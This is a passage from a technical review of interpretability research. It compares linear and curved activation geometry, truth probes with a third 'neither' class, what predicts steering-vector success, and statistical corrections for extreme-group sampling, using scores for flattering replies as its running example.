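
Here q is the share of the slice that belongs to one type, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the types on the two measures. If both gaps are two standard deviations, the covariance is 1.0 in an evenly mixed slice but only 0.19 in a slice where 95% of cases are one type. On a normally distributed continuum, the covariance is the same in every slice. A peak is therefore evidence for types. It appears where the types mix, which is usually the part of the range that extreme sampling discards.

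For flattery, the three measures could be scores from three different judge models. Projections from three layers would be a poor choice, because they come from the same reply and share much of their noise. Biases shared by the judges would cause a milder form of this problem.

Mixture tests on the full range are simpler but more likely to indicate two groups where there is only a continuum, because two normal distributions often fit a skewed continuum better than one does. Real flattery scores are probably skewed.

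### Statements that are neither true nor false

An example can also be in the middle because it belongs to neither group. Most probes for truth learn only from true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether such a statement is true. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on datasets covering city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions.

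Conformal prediction gave probes trained only on true and false statements a way to abstain. It turns a probe's score into a set of plausible labels, which could contain "true", "false", both or no label. A statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. Probes trained on true, false and invented statements did substantially better, including a fairly ordinary classifier that used only the last token. Most of that classifier's advantage probably came from training on the invented statements.

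Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the direction that separates true statements from all others with the direction that separates false statements from all others. The two directions had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean a single shared axis and 2 would mean two perpendicular ones. If "neither" were halfway along a line from false to true, the directions would be exact opposites, with an effective rank of 1. The researchers conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites.

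The result is good evidence that the "neither" group lies well off the line between the other two groups, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood are unrelated directions. If the averages of the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, the two directions would have a cosine of −0.5 instead of −1 and, by the usual formula, an effective rank of 1.93, whatever the relationship between true and false statements on their own.

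The third group could also be separate because its names are unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues found features that respond to whether an entity is familiar to a model, and every invented statement contains names that were not in the model's training data. Half-true or disputed claims about familiar things might lie somewhere else, perhaps halfway between true and false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples.

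In a later study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) applied the three-way probe to 12 models and interpreted its third group, "neither", as suspended belief. They measured how often a believed statement stays believed when the model considers it alongside each of the other statements it doesn't reject. The probability that the probe gave a statement on its own explained only 39–47% of the variation in this stability (the median across models in each of three domains). In 83.3% of the combinations of model and domain, less stable beliefs moved more when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did. A third category and degrees of belief can therefore coexist, and a single axis from false to true would miss much of both. However, the study uses the same three types of statement, so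 it doesn't test whether "suspended belief" is the right name for the third group.

Some replies with middling flattery scores could be similar cases. A reply that asks the user to clarify a question might score 50 because the judge has nothing to rate, not because it contains moderate praise.

### Curved paths between known values

The best tests of curvature use concepts with known intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely match that distribution. The mean of the list is then a graded concept whose exact value the researchers know.

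The researchers collected activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, in steps of 50, all with a standard deviation of 100. The activations lay along a smooth curve. The researchers then added half the difference in means between the 300 and 700 groups to activations from the 300 group, aiming for a mean of 500. The predictions moved to a mean of 500 but became much too spread out, which someone who had sampled only the two extremes would not expect. For comparison, an even mixture of the two original distributions would have a standard deviation of 224. Moving along a curve fitted through the intermediate groups kept the standard deviation close to 100.

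A straight path could have produced the target distribution. Apart from a normalization step, the model converts its last-layer activations into log probabilities linearly. Averaging the logarithms of two normal densities with means of 300 and 700 and equal spread gives, after normalization, the logarithm of a normal density with a mean of 500 and the same spread. The straight path therefore fails because of how this model arranges its activations.

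The midpoint between two extremes may be closer to uncertainty about which extreme applies than to a value in between. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through, the mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The midpoint of a flattery direction could therefore represent uncertainty about whether to praise the user rather than a moderate level of praise.

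In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities.

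Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, and straight-line distances between activations matched them less well. The researchers also moved activations from each answer's average to every other answer's average, both along the curve and in a straight line. They measured how much the model's outputs differed from the ones it gives naturally, so lower numbers are better.

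| Concept | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line | Output deviation, curved path | Output deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day, month, letter or age.

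Weekdays and months form loops, so there is no reason to expect a line to fit them. Ages are the more important case because they run from low to high, like a flattery scale. Someone who sampled only the youngest and oldest ages would get a usable difference in means but no sign that the ages in between lie off the line connecting the two extremes.

The comparison of steering methods is somewhat unfair because the curve passes through the averages of the intermediate answers, while the straight line uses only the two ends. It is still strong evidence that the intermediate values don't lie on the line. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would reproduce the natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for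 ages.

Each day or age is an answer the model can give, and layer 28 is close to the point where the model has to choose one answer over its neighbours. No word corresponds to a flattery level of 60, so the path for flattery could be straighter than the paths for days and ages.

### How far paths bend

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied broader and less orderly concepts. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters play about 2,000 personas, including professions and literary characters, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between any two personas through these links. They divided the length of this route by the straight-line distance to measure how far the route deviates from a straight line.

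The routes predicted behaviour moderately better than straight lines. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance correctly identified which of two personas behaved more like a third persona 62.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the routes. But about a third of that gain came from giving less weight to directions in which personas commonly vary, which works in a flat space too.

The routes improved accuracy by 11–12 percentage points among the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, but by only 1–1.5 points among the quarter with the lowest. Steering showed the same pattern. For high-ratio pairs in Llama, intermediate personas on the curved path gave more consistent replies than those on the straight path (0.72 against 0.58 on a similarity scale). For low-ratio pairs, the methods performed about equally well because the two paths nearly coincide.

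Xu and colleagues recommend the curved method when the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is above 1.2, as it is for about 60% of random pairs. A path 20% longer than a straight line can bend a lot. For example, a circular arc with that ratio turns through 118 degrees, and the distance from its midpoint to the straight line is 28% of the line's length.

The ratio depends on more than bending. Routes that hop between 2,000 scattered points zigzag even in a flat space, and the method measures each hop relative to the local variation, so a ratio of 1 doesn't necessarily mean a straight path. Personas also have no natural order, so a persona between a paediatrician and a fictional villain doesn't represent a middling score on a single trait.

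In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) studied individual traits and behaviours, which are closer to flattery. They trained several neural networks to compress and reconstruct activations, then compared the length of the shortest path through each compressed space with that of a straight line. The ratio of path length to line length varied between self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and was often well above 1. They took this as evidence against a linear geometry.

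That inference has two problems. The path length is in the units of the original activations, while the straight line is in the units of the compressed space, so a network that doubled every distance when reconstructing activations would give a ratio of 2 even in a perfectly flat space. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the networks' outputs differ, which tend to be regions without data. The datasets have such a region by design. For the behaviours, every example gives one of two opposed answers. For traits such as humour, the researchers kept neutral replies that scored 5–20 and expressive ones that scored 90–100. Some of the measured distortion could therefore come from the lack of intermediate examples.

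The steering results are mixed. Curveball steering adds products and powers of the activation's coordinates, computes a difference in means in that larger space, and translates the movement back into a curved path. Across eight concepts and two models, it had a larger effect than a straight vector in ten cases, a smaller effect in five and an equal effect in one. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight vector. For rudeness in the same model, it raised the judge's score by only 26.1 points, compared with 85.7 for the straight vector. In Phi-3.5-mini, it had the larger effect on rudeness, at 100 points compared with 61.

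Geometry alone could explain these results only if the same concept were straight in one model and curved in the other. That is possible, but the choice of settings seems at least as likely an explanation. The results also measure how well each method pushes a model towards an extreme, not where moderately rude replies would lie.

### Linear recovery of graded scores

Several studies have used linear probes to predict graded quantities from activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear regressions on Llama-2 activations to predict the locations of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. A small neural network, which can fit curved relationships, predicted them only slightly better. They took this small difference as strong evidence that models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a way that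 a linear probe can read.

A linear probe can predict a score well even when the activations follow a strongly curved path. Suppose activations follow a half circle as the score rises, with examples spread evenly along it. A linear regression of the score on the activations would have an R² of 0.985, so a nonlinear probe could raise R² by at most 0.015. Yet the midpoint between the two ends would be far from the real middle examples, at a distance of half the length of the straight line joining the ends.

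A good linear fit therefore shows that examples fall in roughly the right order along some direction, but not that they lie on a line. In Sarfati and colleagues' number-list experiment, the activations followed a curve, yet a linear classifier with a separate direction for each of the nine means was 87–99% accurate, depending on the layer. A probe trained only to separate lists with means of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs further up the scale.

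Spelling also explains part of the probes' success at predicting where places are. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted locations from the names alone and found that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the original R² for places in the world and the United States. The activation probes still recovered 63–77% of the variation that spelling left unexplained, so most of the remaining signal seems to be real. For places within New York City, the scores were too low to separate knowledge of the city's layout from cues in the names.

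Other evidence for linear recovery has similar limits. *Activations as Features* (2025) predicted graded essay scores with linear probes, which beat small neural networks on all three models it compared. A nonlinear probe can in principle imitate a linear one, so the networks probably did worse because they overfit, and their results are weak evidence about the shape of the path. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) recovered ordered labels from models that process images and text, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, describing the rating scale in the prompt raised the rank correlation to about 0.76, from a range of 0.255 to 0.365. But the probe learned separate weights for each grade, so it could have recovered the labels even if the grades lie along a curve.

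Frising and Balcells's personality regressions gave the same directions across different prompts. This is evidence that the directions are stable, but a direction can be stable even if the activations follow a curved path. For political position, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes earlier probing work as finding approximately linear directions.

### Which concepts are straight

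The evidence supports a rough sorting, with very different levels of confidence.

| Concept | Shape the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Closed loops |
| Letters, ages and the mean of a list of numbers | Curves with two ends |
| Truth, with invented statements included | A third group off the line between true and false |
| Personas | Nearly straight between some pairs, apparently curved between others |
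| Power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and sadness | Possibly curved, since bent steering worked better in both models, but with no middle examples |
| Humour | Possibly straight, since straight steering worked better in both models, but with no middle examples |
| Rudeness, corrigibility and excitement | Unclear, since the better method depended on the model or the two tied |
| Places, dates, essay scores, personality traits and political position | Readable with a linear probe, but the path could still be curved |

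Studies have found the clearest curves in concepts with exact values that researchers can set, such as age. The studies with the clearest linear results measured prediction instead of shape, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what each study tested. Flattery has no exact values and resembles the personality traits and rudeness more than it resembles age, so its shape is still unknown. Researchers could test it with replies that score around 50, provided that several judges agree those replies are moderately flattering.

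## Do more extreme contrasts make better steering vectors?

More extreme contrasts probably don't make steering vectors much better if a researcher has plenty of scored examples and tunes the strength of the intervention. No published steering study seems to have varied the cutoff, so this answer relies mainly on derivation. Researchers have studied the related question of whether behaviours, datasets or layers with better separated groups are easier to steer, but their results appear to conflict. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relation across 50 behaviours, while other studies have found fairly strong ones.

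### How researchers measure steering success

Steering experiments test a direction by its effect on a model's output. With multiple-choice questions, the usual measure of this effect is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The researcher adds αw for several values of α, averages this difference over the test questions at each value, and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope, called steerability, is how much the logit difference rises per unit of α. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) introduced this measure and found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

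A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, and the vectors pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

For free text, a judge model scores how strongly each reply shows the trait. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score trait expression, coherence and relevance from 0 to 100, and tried coefficients (α) from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, trait expression rose and then fell as α increased, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Because trait expression rises and then falls, a single slope would describe it badly, and the result for a vector depends on which α the researcher reports.

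Steering is also an insensitive test of a direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same datasets using seven types of prompt. Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no type clearly steered better than the others on average. A steering test is therefore unlikely to distinguish the directions from full-range regression and the outer quarters in the earlier cubic example, which differ by about 5 degrees.

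### No relation across 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak studied five kinds of behaviour: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, persona archetypes such as pirates, public figures, and styles such as writing in capitals. For each behaviour, they paired each of 20 questions with ten prompts, five that elicit the behaviour and five that elicit the opposite or neutral behaviour, which gave 200 examples. They used the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B as the steering vector, then compared the separation between the groups with the average trait score of the steered replies.

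The correlation was −0.045 (R² = 0.002, p = 0.756), and the rank correlation was −0.122. The sample of 50 is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relation is unlikely.

It is less clear what the predictor was. The paper describes separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait expression between the two groups of examples. The published regression slope of −0.055 and the correlation together imply that the predictor's standard deviation was about 0.8 times that of the outcome, a trait score from 0 to 100. Such similar spreads would be natural if the predictor was also a gap in trait scores, and something of a coincidence if it was the length of a vector. If the predictor was a gap in scores, the test comes fairly close to measuring whether more extreme groups give better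 steering.

Even so, differences between the kinds of behaviour could hide a relation within each kind. When Bas and Novak told the model to adopt each behaviour, average trait scores were almost the same for personality traits (87.9), persona archetypes (88.7) and public figures (89.1). With steering, they were 90.8, 67.1 and 51.4 respectively. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. If so, a wide gap between a Marie Curie group and its opposite would not supply that knowledge either.

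### Larger datasets and shorter vectors

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to compute each vector. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients. Vectors from larger datasets could be used at higher coefficients and steered better, even though the raw difference between the groups was smaller. The paper plots this result for only one persona, a vegan.

Bas and Novak attribute the shrinkage to regression to the mean, but averaging out noise is enough to explain it. Suppose w is the true difference in means, V is the total variance of activations within each group, and each group has n independent examples. The estimated difference ŵ then has an average squared length of

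|w|² + 2V/n

The second term is sampling noise, which lengthens the vector almost entirely in irrelevant directions. If 2V is 10 times |w|², a vector from 10 examples per group is about 41% too long and 45 degrees from the true direction. With 100 per group, it is 5% too long and 18 degrees away. The larger dataset therefore gives a shorter vector that disturbs the model less for the same movement along w.

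Bas and Novak conclude that researchers should collect more examples instead of looking for maximally distinct pairs. The advice to collect more examples follows from their experiment, but the advice against looking for maximally distinct pairs doesn't, because they never varied how distinct the pairs were while holding the number of examples fixed.

### Studies that found predictors

Im and Li argue that the separability of a dataset limits how well steering can work. Braun's results support this. Braun used two measures that adjust for the spread of the data: the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference within each pair of examples, and d′, which is essentially Cohen's d measured along the steering vector. Across the 36 datasets, both had statistically significant correlations with steerability, with the average effect on individual questions, and with the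 share of questions on which steering backfired.

The lengths of the steering vectors reflect this agreement between pairs. Differences within individual pairs had roughly similar lengths in all the datasets, but those that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and under 0.25 between the differences and the steering vector. A steering vector can therefore be long because its pairs' differences point in similar directions, even if no pair is especially extreme.

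Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. Their main measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within both groups:

SNR = |w|² / (V₁ + V₀)

They treated each dataset at each layer as one observation and found correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 between SNR and steerability, depending on the model. With all models combined, the correlation was 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

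They also tested the squared length on its own, using the 26 persona datasets. This test is the most useful evidence on whether raw and standardized separation behave differently. Each cell gives the ordinary correlation with steerability, then the rank correlation.

| Model | Squared length | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
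| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

A vector's raw length predicts steerability fairly well in the Qwen and Gemma models, but poorly in the Llama models by the ordinary correlation. Some of this predictive success comes from how Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability. They used the slope per multiple of the unscaled vector, so doubling a vector's length would double its slope if the logits respond linearly, even with no change in direction.

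*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by tuning α separately at each layer. It used d′ to choose which layer to steer for five behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility, in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five values of α takes 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ raised this to 97%.

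The method also worked for free text, which GPT-4o-mini scored for the behaviour and for fluency. Hundia and colleagues rejected any setting that made more than a few replies incoherent. With activations averaged over each reply's tokens, the top layer achieved a median of 89% of the best improvement and the top three achieved 100%. With activations from the last token only, the top layer achieved 33%. None of the three strategies they compared chose layers at random, so the method could have succeeded partly because many layers work about equally well.

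### Separable but hard to steer

High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a logistic regression probe that was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. A better predictor was how often the correct next word appeared when Billa applied the model's final output step directly to a layer's activations. Across 24 concepts, the peak of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

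In speech models, steering does not always help more at layers where probes are more accurate. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 for speaker sex or gender in Whisper, but 0.64 for speaker age in HuBERT.

Similarly, in Braun's less steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the difference in means, but logistic regression and LDA still separated them almost completely. This is only weak evidence that the models represent those behaviours clearly, because training examples are easy to separate in thousands of dimensions.

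### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compares | Measure of separation | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | 50 behaviours at one layer of one model | Raw gap in activations or trait scores | Judged trait expression in free text | No relation |
| Braun | 36 datasets at one layer of one model | Agreement between pairs, and d′ | Change in answer logits | Both predict success |
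| Bhattarai and Alhanai | 38 datasets at many layers of six models | SNR and agreement between pairs | Slope of answer logits on α | SNR correlates at 0.69–0.82 |
| Hundia and colleagues | Layers within five behaviours in three models | d′ | Accuracy, or judged behaviour in fluent text | Top three layers achieve a median of 90–100% of the best gain |

The use of a raw gap probably explains part of the disagreement. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Bhattarai and Alhanai's data showed no linear correlation between squared length and steerability. But the rank correlation in that model was 0.49, compared with −0.122 for Bas and Novak. A few very long vectors, perhaps from late layers, could have weakened the linear correlation in the pooled data, whereas Bas and Novak used only one layer. And if Bas and Novak's predictor was a gap in trait scores, the comparison with vector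 length doesn't apply.

The choice of behaviours seems at least as important. In the multiple-choice studies, steering only has to change the model's preference between two given answers, so the model never has to write a convincing imitation of Marie Curie. Braun's datasets come from the same collection as Bhattarai and Alhanai's persona datasets, so the two studies are not fully independent. However, Bhattarai and Alhanai found equally strong correlations for datasets on truthfulness and safety.

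The null result may come from how Bas and Novak measured the outcome. Their use of free text doesn't explain it by itself, since d′ also picked out good layers when a judge scored free text. But they measured the level of trait expression after steering, not the change from the model's usual behaviour, so a trait the model already shows would score highly even if steering did nothing. They also don't specify which coefficients went into each behaviour's average. If the average covered the whole range from 1 to 20, long vectors would score lower because they make the model incoherent at smaller coefficients.

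The studies differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which matters most. Calculating d′ for the 50 behaviours would be a simple test of the first explanation.

### The same direction at different cutoffs

The correlations in these studies come from comparing different behaviours, datasets or layers, so they may not apply when a researcher changes the cutoff within one distribution of scores. In the running example, moving from a median split to the outer tenths raises Cohen's d from 0.87 to 1.97. SNR rises almost fivefold, because the squared length of the difference in means grows while the variance within the groups hardly changes. Yet on a straight path both splits give the same direction, so the two vectors would steer identically once rescaled to the same length.

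If the vectors aren't rescaled, the longer one needs a smaller coefficient α, because steering moves the activation by α times the vector's length. Suppose steering towards flattery works best when it moves activations by the equivalent of 60 points, and replies become incoherent beyond that.

| Replies used to build the vector | Movement at α = 0.5 | Movement at α = 2 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
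| Median split | 12 points | 48 points | 2.5 |
| Outer quarters | 19 points | 76 points | 1.6 |
| Outer tenths | 26 points | 105 points | 1.1 |

A researcher who compared these vectors at α = 0.5 would probably conclude that the vector from the outer tenths steers best. At α = 2, that vector would overshoot by 45 points and look the worst, but neither result would reflect the quality of its direction.

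Stricter cutoffs can still improve steering by reducing sampling noise. With 500 recorded activations and 99 other directions of equal variance, the typical error derived earlier was 48 degrees for a median split and 27 degrees for the outer tenths of a larger pool. At equal length, the vector from the outer tenths moves activations about 33% further along the true flattery direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai's simulations support this. They used artificial activations with a known concept direction and 400 pairs per dataset, and varied the gap between the groups. They correlated the signal-to-noise ratio with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one within each set-up, and the median correlation across set-ups was 0.92.

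The advantage of more extreme contrasts nearly disappears when the researcher has already recorded activations for 10,000 scored replies. The vectors from all three cutoffs are then typically 12 to 14 degrees away from the concept direction, so their components along that direction differ by less than 1%. If the bottom tenth contains many refusals, or if activations follow a curved path as the score rises, the vector from the outer tenths could easily be the worst of the three.

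## Which corrections suit work on activations?

For most work on activations, the best correction is to include the replies with middling scores and fit a regression on the scores. Those replies have usually been scored already, and the regression takes little more computation than a difference in means. Corrections that use only the extreme groups can recover a full-range correlation under fairly strong assumptions, but they can't show what happens at the scores in between.

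### Recommendations from psychology

Preacher and colleagues recommend using the full range of scores by default and think extreme groups should be used rarely. They ask researchers who use extreme groups to justify the choice, keep the numerical scores after selection, and avoid collecting the full range only to delete the middle.

The default, using the full range, requires little extra storage in activation research. In the running example, the 5,000 replies in the middle half would add about 41 megabytes of activations for one layer and one token. But standard regression on the full range assumes a linear relationship, constant scatter and normally distributed errors.

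Preacher and colleagues say that researchers who justify sampling extremes should do more than mention statistical power. They should show that low power is a real problem in their study and that they can safely assume a linear relationship. For activations, we would add a cost estimate. If recording an activation costs less than about a sixth as much as scoring a reply, regression on all the scored replies is the better choice according to the earlier calculation.

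Preacher and colleagues say that keeping the numerical scores is perhaps the most important change researchers could make. It takes no extra data, and it raises efficiency from 0.81 to 0.93 when the sample is the top and bottom quarters. Their advice against deleting the middle applies to most of the filtered datasets described earlier. A lab that saved the text of its discarded replies can follow that advice by running the model on those replies again.

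These recommendations come from studies with one predictor and one outcome. They cover power and effect size, but not the angle of a vector in thousands of dimensions.

### Correcting a correlation

A researcher who has only the extremes can estimate the full-range correlation with a formula for range restriction. It is the earlier formula for the inflated correlation, solved for the full-range value ρ, and it assumes the same straight line and constant scatter:

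ρ = r′ / √(k − (k − 1)r′²)

Here r′ is the correlation in the extreme groups, and k is the variance of the kept scores divided by the variance of all the scores.

For the outer quarters in the running example, r′ is 0.62 and k is 1.857. The expression under the root is 1.857 − 0.857 × 0.384 = 1.528, and its square root is 1.236. Dividing 0.62 by 1.236 gives 0.50, the correct full-range value. Preacher and colleagues trace the formula to Karl Pearson in 1903 and say they hadn't seen it in any recent study that used extreme groups.

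The scores don't have to be normally distributed if the researcher can calculate k from the scores of the whole pool. Without those scores, they have to use the normal formula for k, but the error seems small. If flattery scores followed the exponential distribution used earlier, k for the outer quarters would be 1.77, and using the normal value of 1.857 instead would give a corrected correlation of 0.49.

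Curved relationships and uneven scatter are more serious problems. The table applies the correction to four patterns that all have a full-range correlation of 0.50 with normal scores.

| How the projection depends on the score | Corrected from the outer quarters | Corrected from the outer tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, constant scatter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jump at a score of 50, flat on both sides | 0.47 | 0.39 |
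| Proportional to the cube of the standardized score | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Straight line, with twice the scatter variance at 35 and 65 as at 50 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the scatter variance grows towards the ends in proportion to 1 + s². The correction is fairly robust for the outer quarters and much less so for the outer tenths. The researcher can't determine from the extreme groups which row applies.

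If scores and projections are jointly normal, the corrected correlation also gives the accuracy of a median split on the full range:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A correlation of 0.50 implies 67%, which matches the running example. This conversion could help readers compare published probes that used different cutoffs. For the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues, the conversion would require the spread of GPT-4o's ratings before filtering.

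The correction doesn't remove overfitting, so r′ has to be computed on replies that weren't used to find the direction. It also doesn't remove noise in the scores. de Haas gives the standard formula for this, in which the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The researcher should use reliabilities from the full range, because combining two tails inflates reliability too.

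### Oversampling the tails

Preacher describes extreme-group sampling as a special case of oversampling that excludes the middle. A milder version takes most replies from the tails and some from the middle. Suppose a lab has 10,000 scored replies and can record activations for 1,000. It could choose 400 at random from each outer quarter and 200 from the middle half.

| | Random sample | 800 from the tails, 200 from the middle | Outer quarters only |
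|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies needed for an equally precise slope | 1,000 | 1,514 | 1,857 |
| Unweighted correlation | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Unweighted accuracy | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Weighted accuracy | 67% | 67% | Can't be calculated |

Adding the 200 middle replies reduces precision by less than a fifth and removes about a third of the inflation in the correlation. Fisher and colleagues (2020) also found in simulations that a wide range of scores reduces the inflation.

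Inverse-probability weights remove the rest. Each reply gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. The 800 tail replies had a 16% chance and get a weight of 6.25, while the 200 middle replies had a 4% chance and get a weight of 25. The weighted sample has the same mix of scores as the original 10,000. The weighted accuracy estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points compared with 1.5 for a random sample of 1,000. Weights can't correct a pure extreme-groups sample, because the middle replies had no chance of selection.

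Whether to use weights depends on the estimate. On a straight path, regressing activations on the score gives an unbiased direction without weights, and adding them would reduce its precision from the equivalent of 1,514 random replies to 1,318. On a curved path, a weighted regression estimates the same direction as full-range regression, but an unweighted one generally doesn't. Accuracy, AUROC, predicted probabilities and regressions that predict the score all need weights.

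Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle (2013), in *A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias*, simulated oversampling without using weights. They made people in the top quarter of a predictor four or eight times as likely to enter the sample, then predicted an outcome that affected 5% of the population. With samples of 250 or more, the largest change was in a logistic regression slope, which rose from 1.17 to 1.21. Predictors correlated with the oversampled one showed no appreciably greater bias. These results are reassuring about unstandardized slopes, but Preacher and colleagues warn that oversampling still seriously inflates R².

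With samples of 100, random sampling was riskier than oversampling. Some estimated slopes exceeded 3.5 when the true value was 0.56, because the samples had only about five positive cases to fit four predictors. Oversampling prevented this by supplying more positive cases. Probes on activations have thousands of predictors, so the same problem occurs at much larger sample sizes, and oversampling alone won't solve it. The probes also need a penalty on the weights or fewer dimensions.

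Hauner and colleagues avoided weights partly because critics say that weights require arbitrary choices to estimate, cause problems for regression coefficients, and make standard errors hard to interpret. The first criticism doesn't apply when a lab sets the selection probabilities itself. To estimate standard errors, the lab can resample replies within each part of the score range and repeat the whole analysis.

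### Regression on the score

Regressing activations on the score uses every reply and gives a vector that is as easy to interpret as a difference in means:

w = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)hᵢ / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

Here sᵢ and hᵢ are the score and activation of reply i, and s̄ is the average score. The vector is a weighted sum of activations, with positive weights for replies that score above average and negative weights for those below. The vector's length is the change in activation per point of score, so it doesn't grow as the cutoff gets stricter.

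This regression recovers the information lost by labeling scores only "high" or "low". Its main limitation is that it treats a rise from 20 to 30 as equal to a rise from 70 to 80, which may not be true of a judge's scale. If the scores are skewed, a few extreme ones can also dominate the fit. Replacing scores with their ranks reduces that influence, and comparing the direction fitted to ranks with the one fitted to raw scores would indicate how much it matters.

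A researcher who wants to predict scores should instead regress the score on the activations. This regression targets the readout direction described earlier. It needs a penalty, and the researcher has to choose the penalty's strength on held-out data.

Regression can also adjust for other traits, such as warmth or length, if the researcher adds their scores as predictors. De Haas warns that this adjustment is difficult when those scores are noisy. In the earlier example, where flattery and warmth correlated at 0.5, the unadjusted direction was 27 degrees from the flattery vector. Adjusting for a warmth score with a reliability of 0.80 would reduce the error to 7 degrees, assuming the flattery scores have no noise.

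### More than two slices

Cutting the scores into several slices keeps the simplicity of group averages and lets the researcher see whether the direction changes along the scale. Zhang, Yu and Wu (2018), in *Overlapping Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, set out how to turn the slice averages into directions. The researcher calculates

Γ = Σ pₕ(mₕ − m)(mₕ − m)ᵀ

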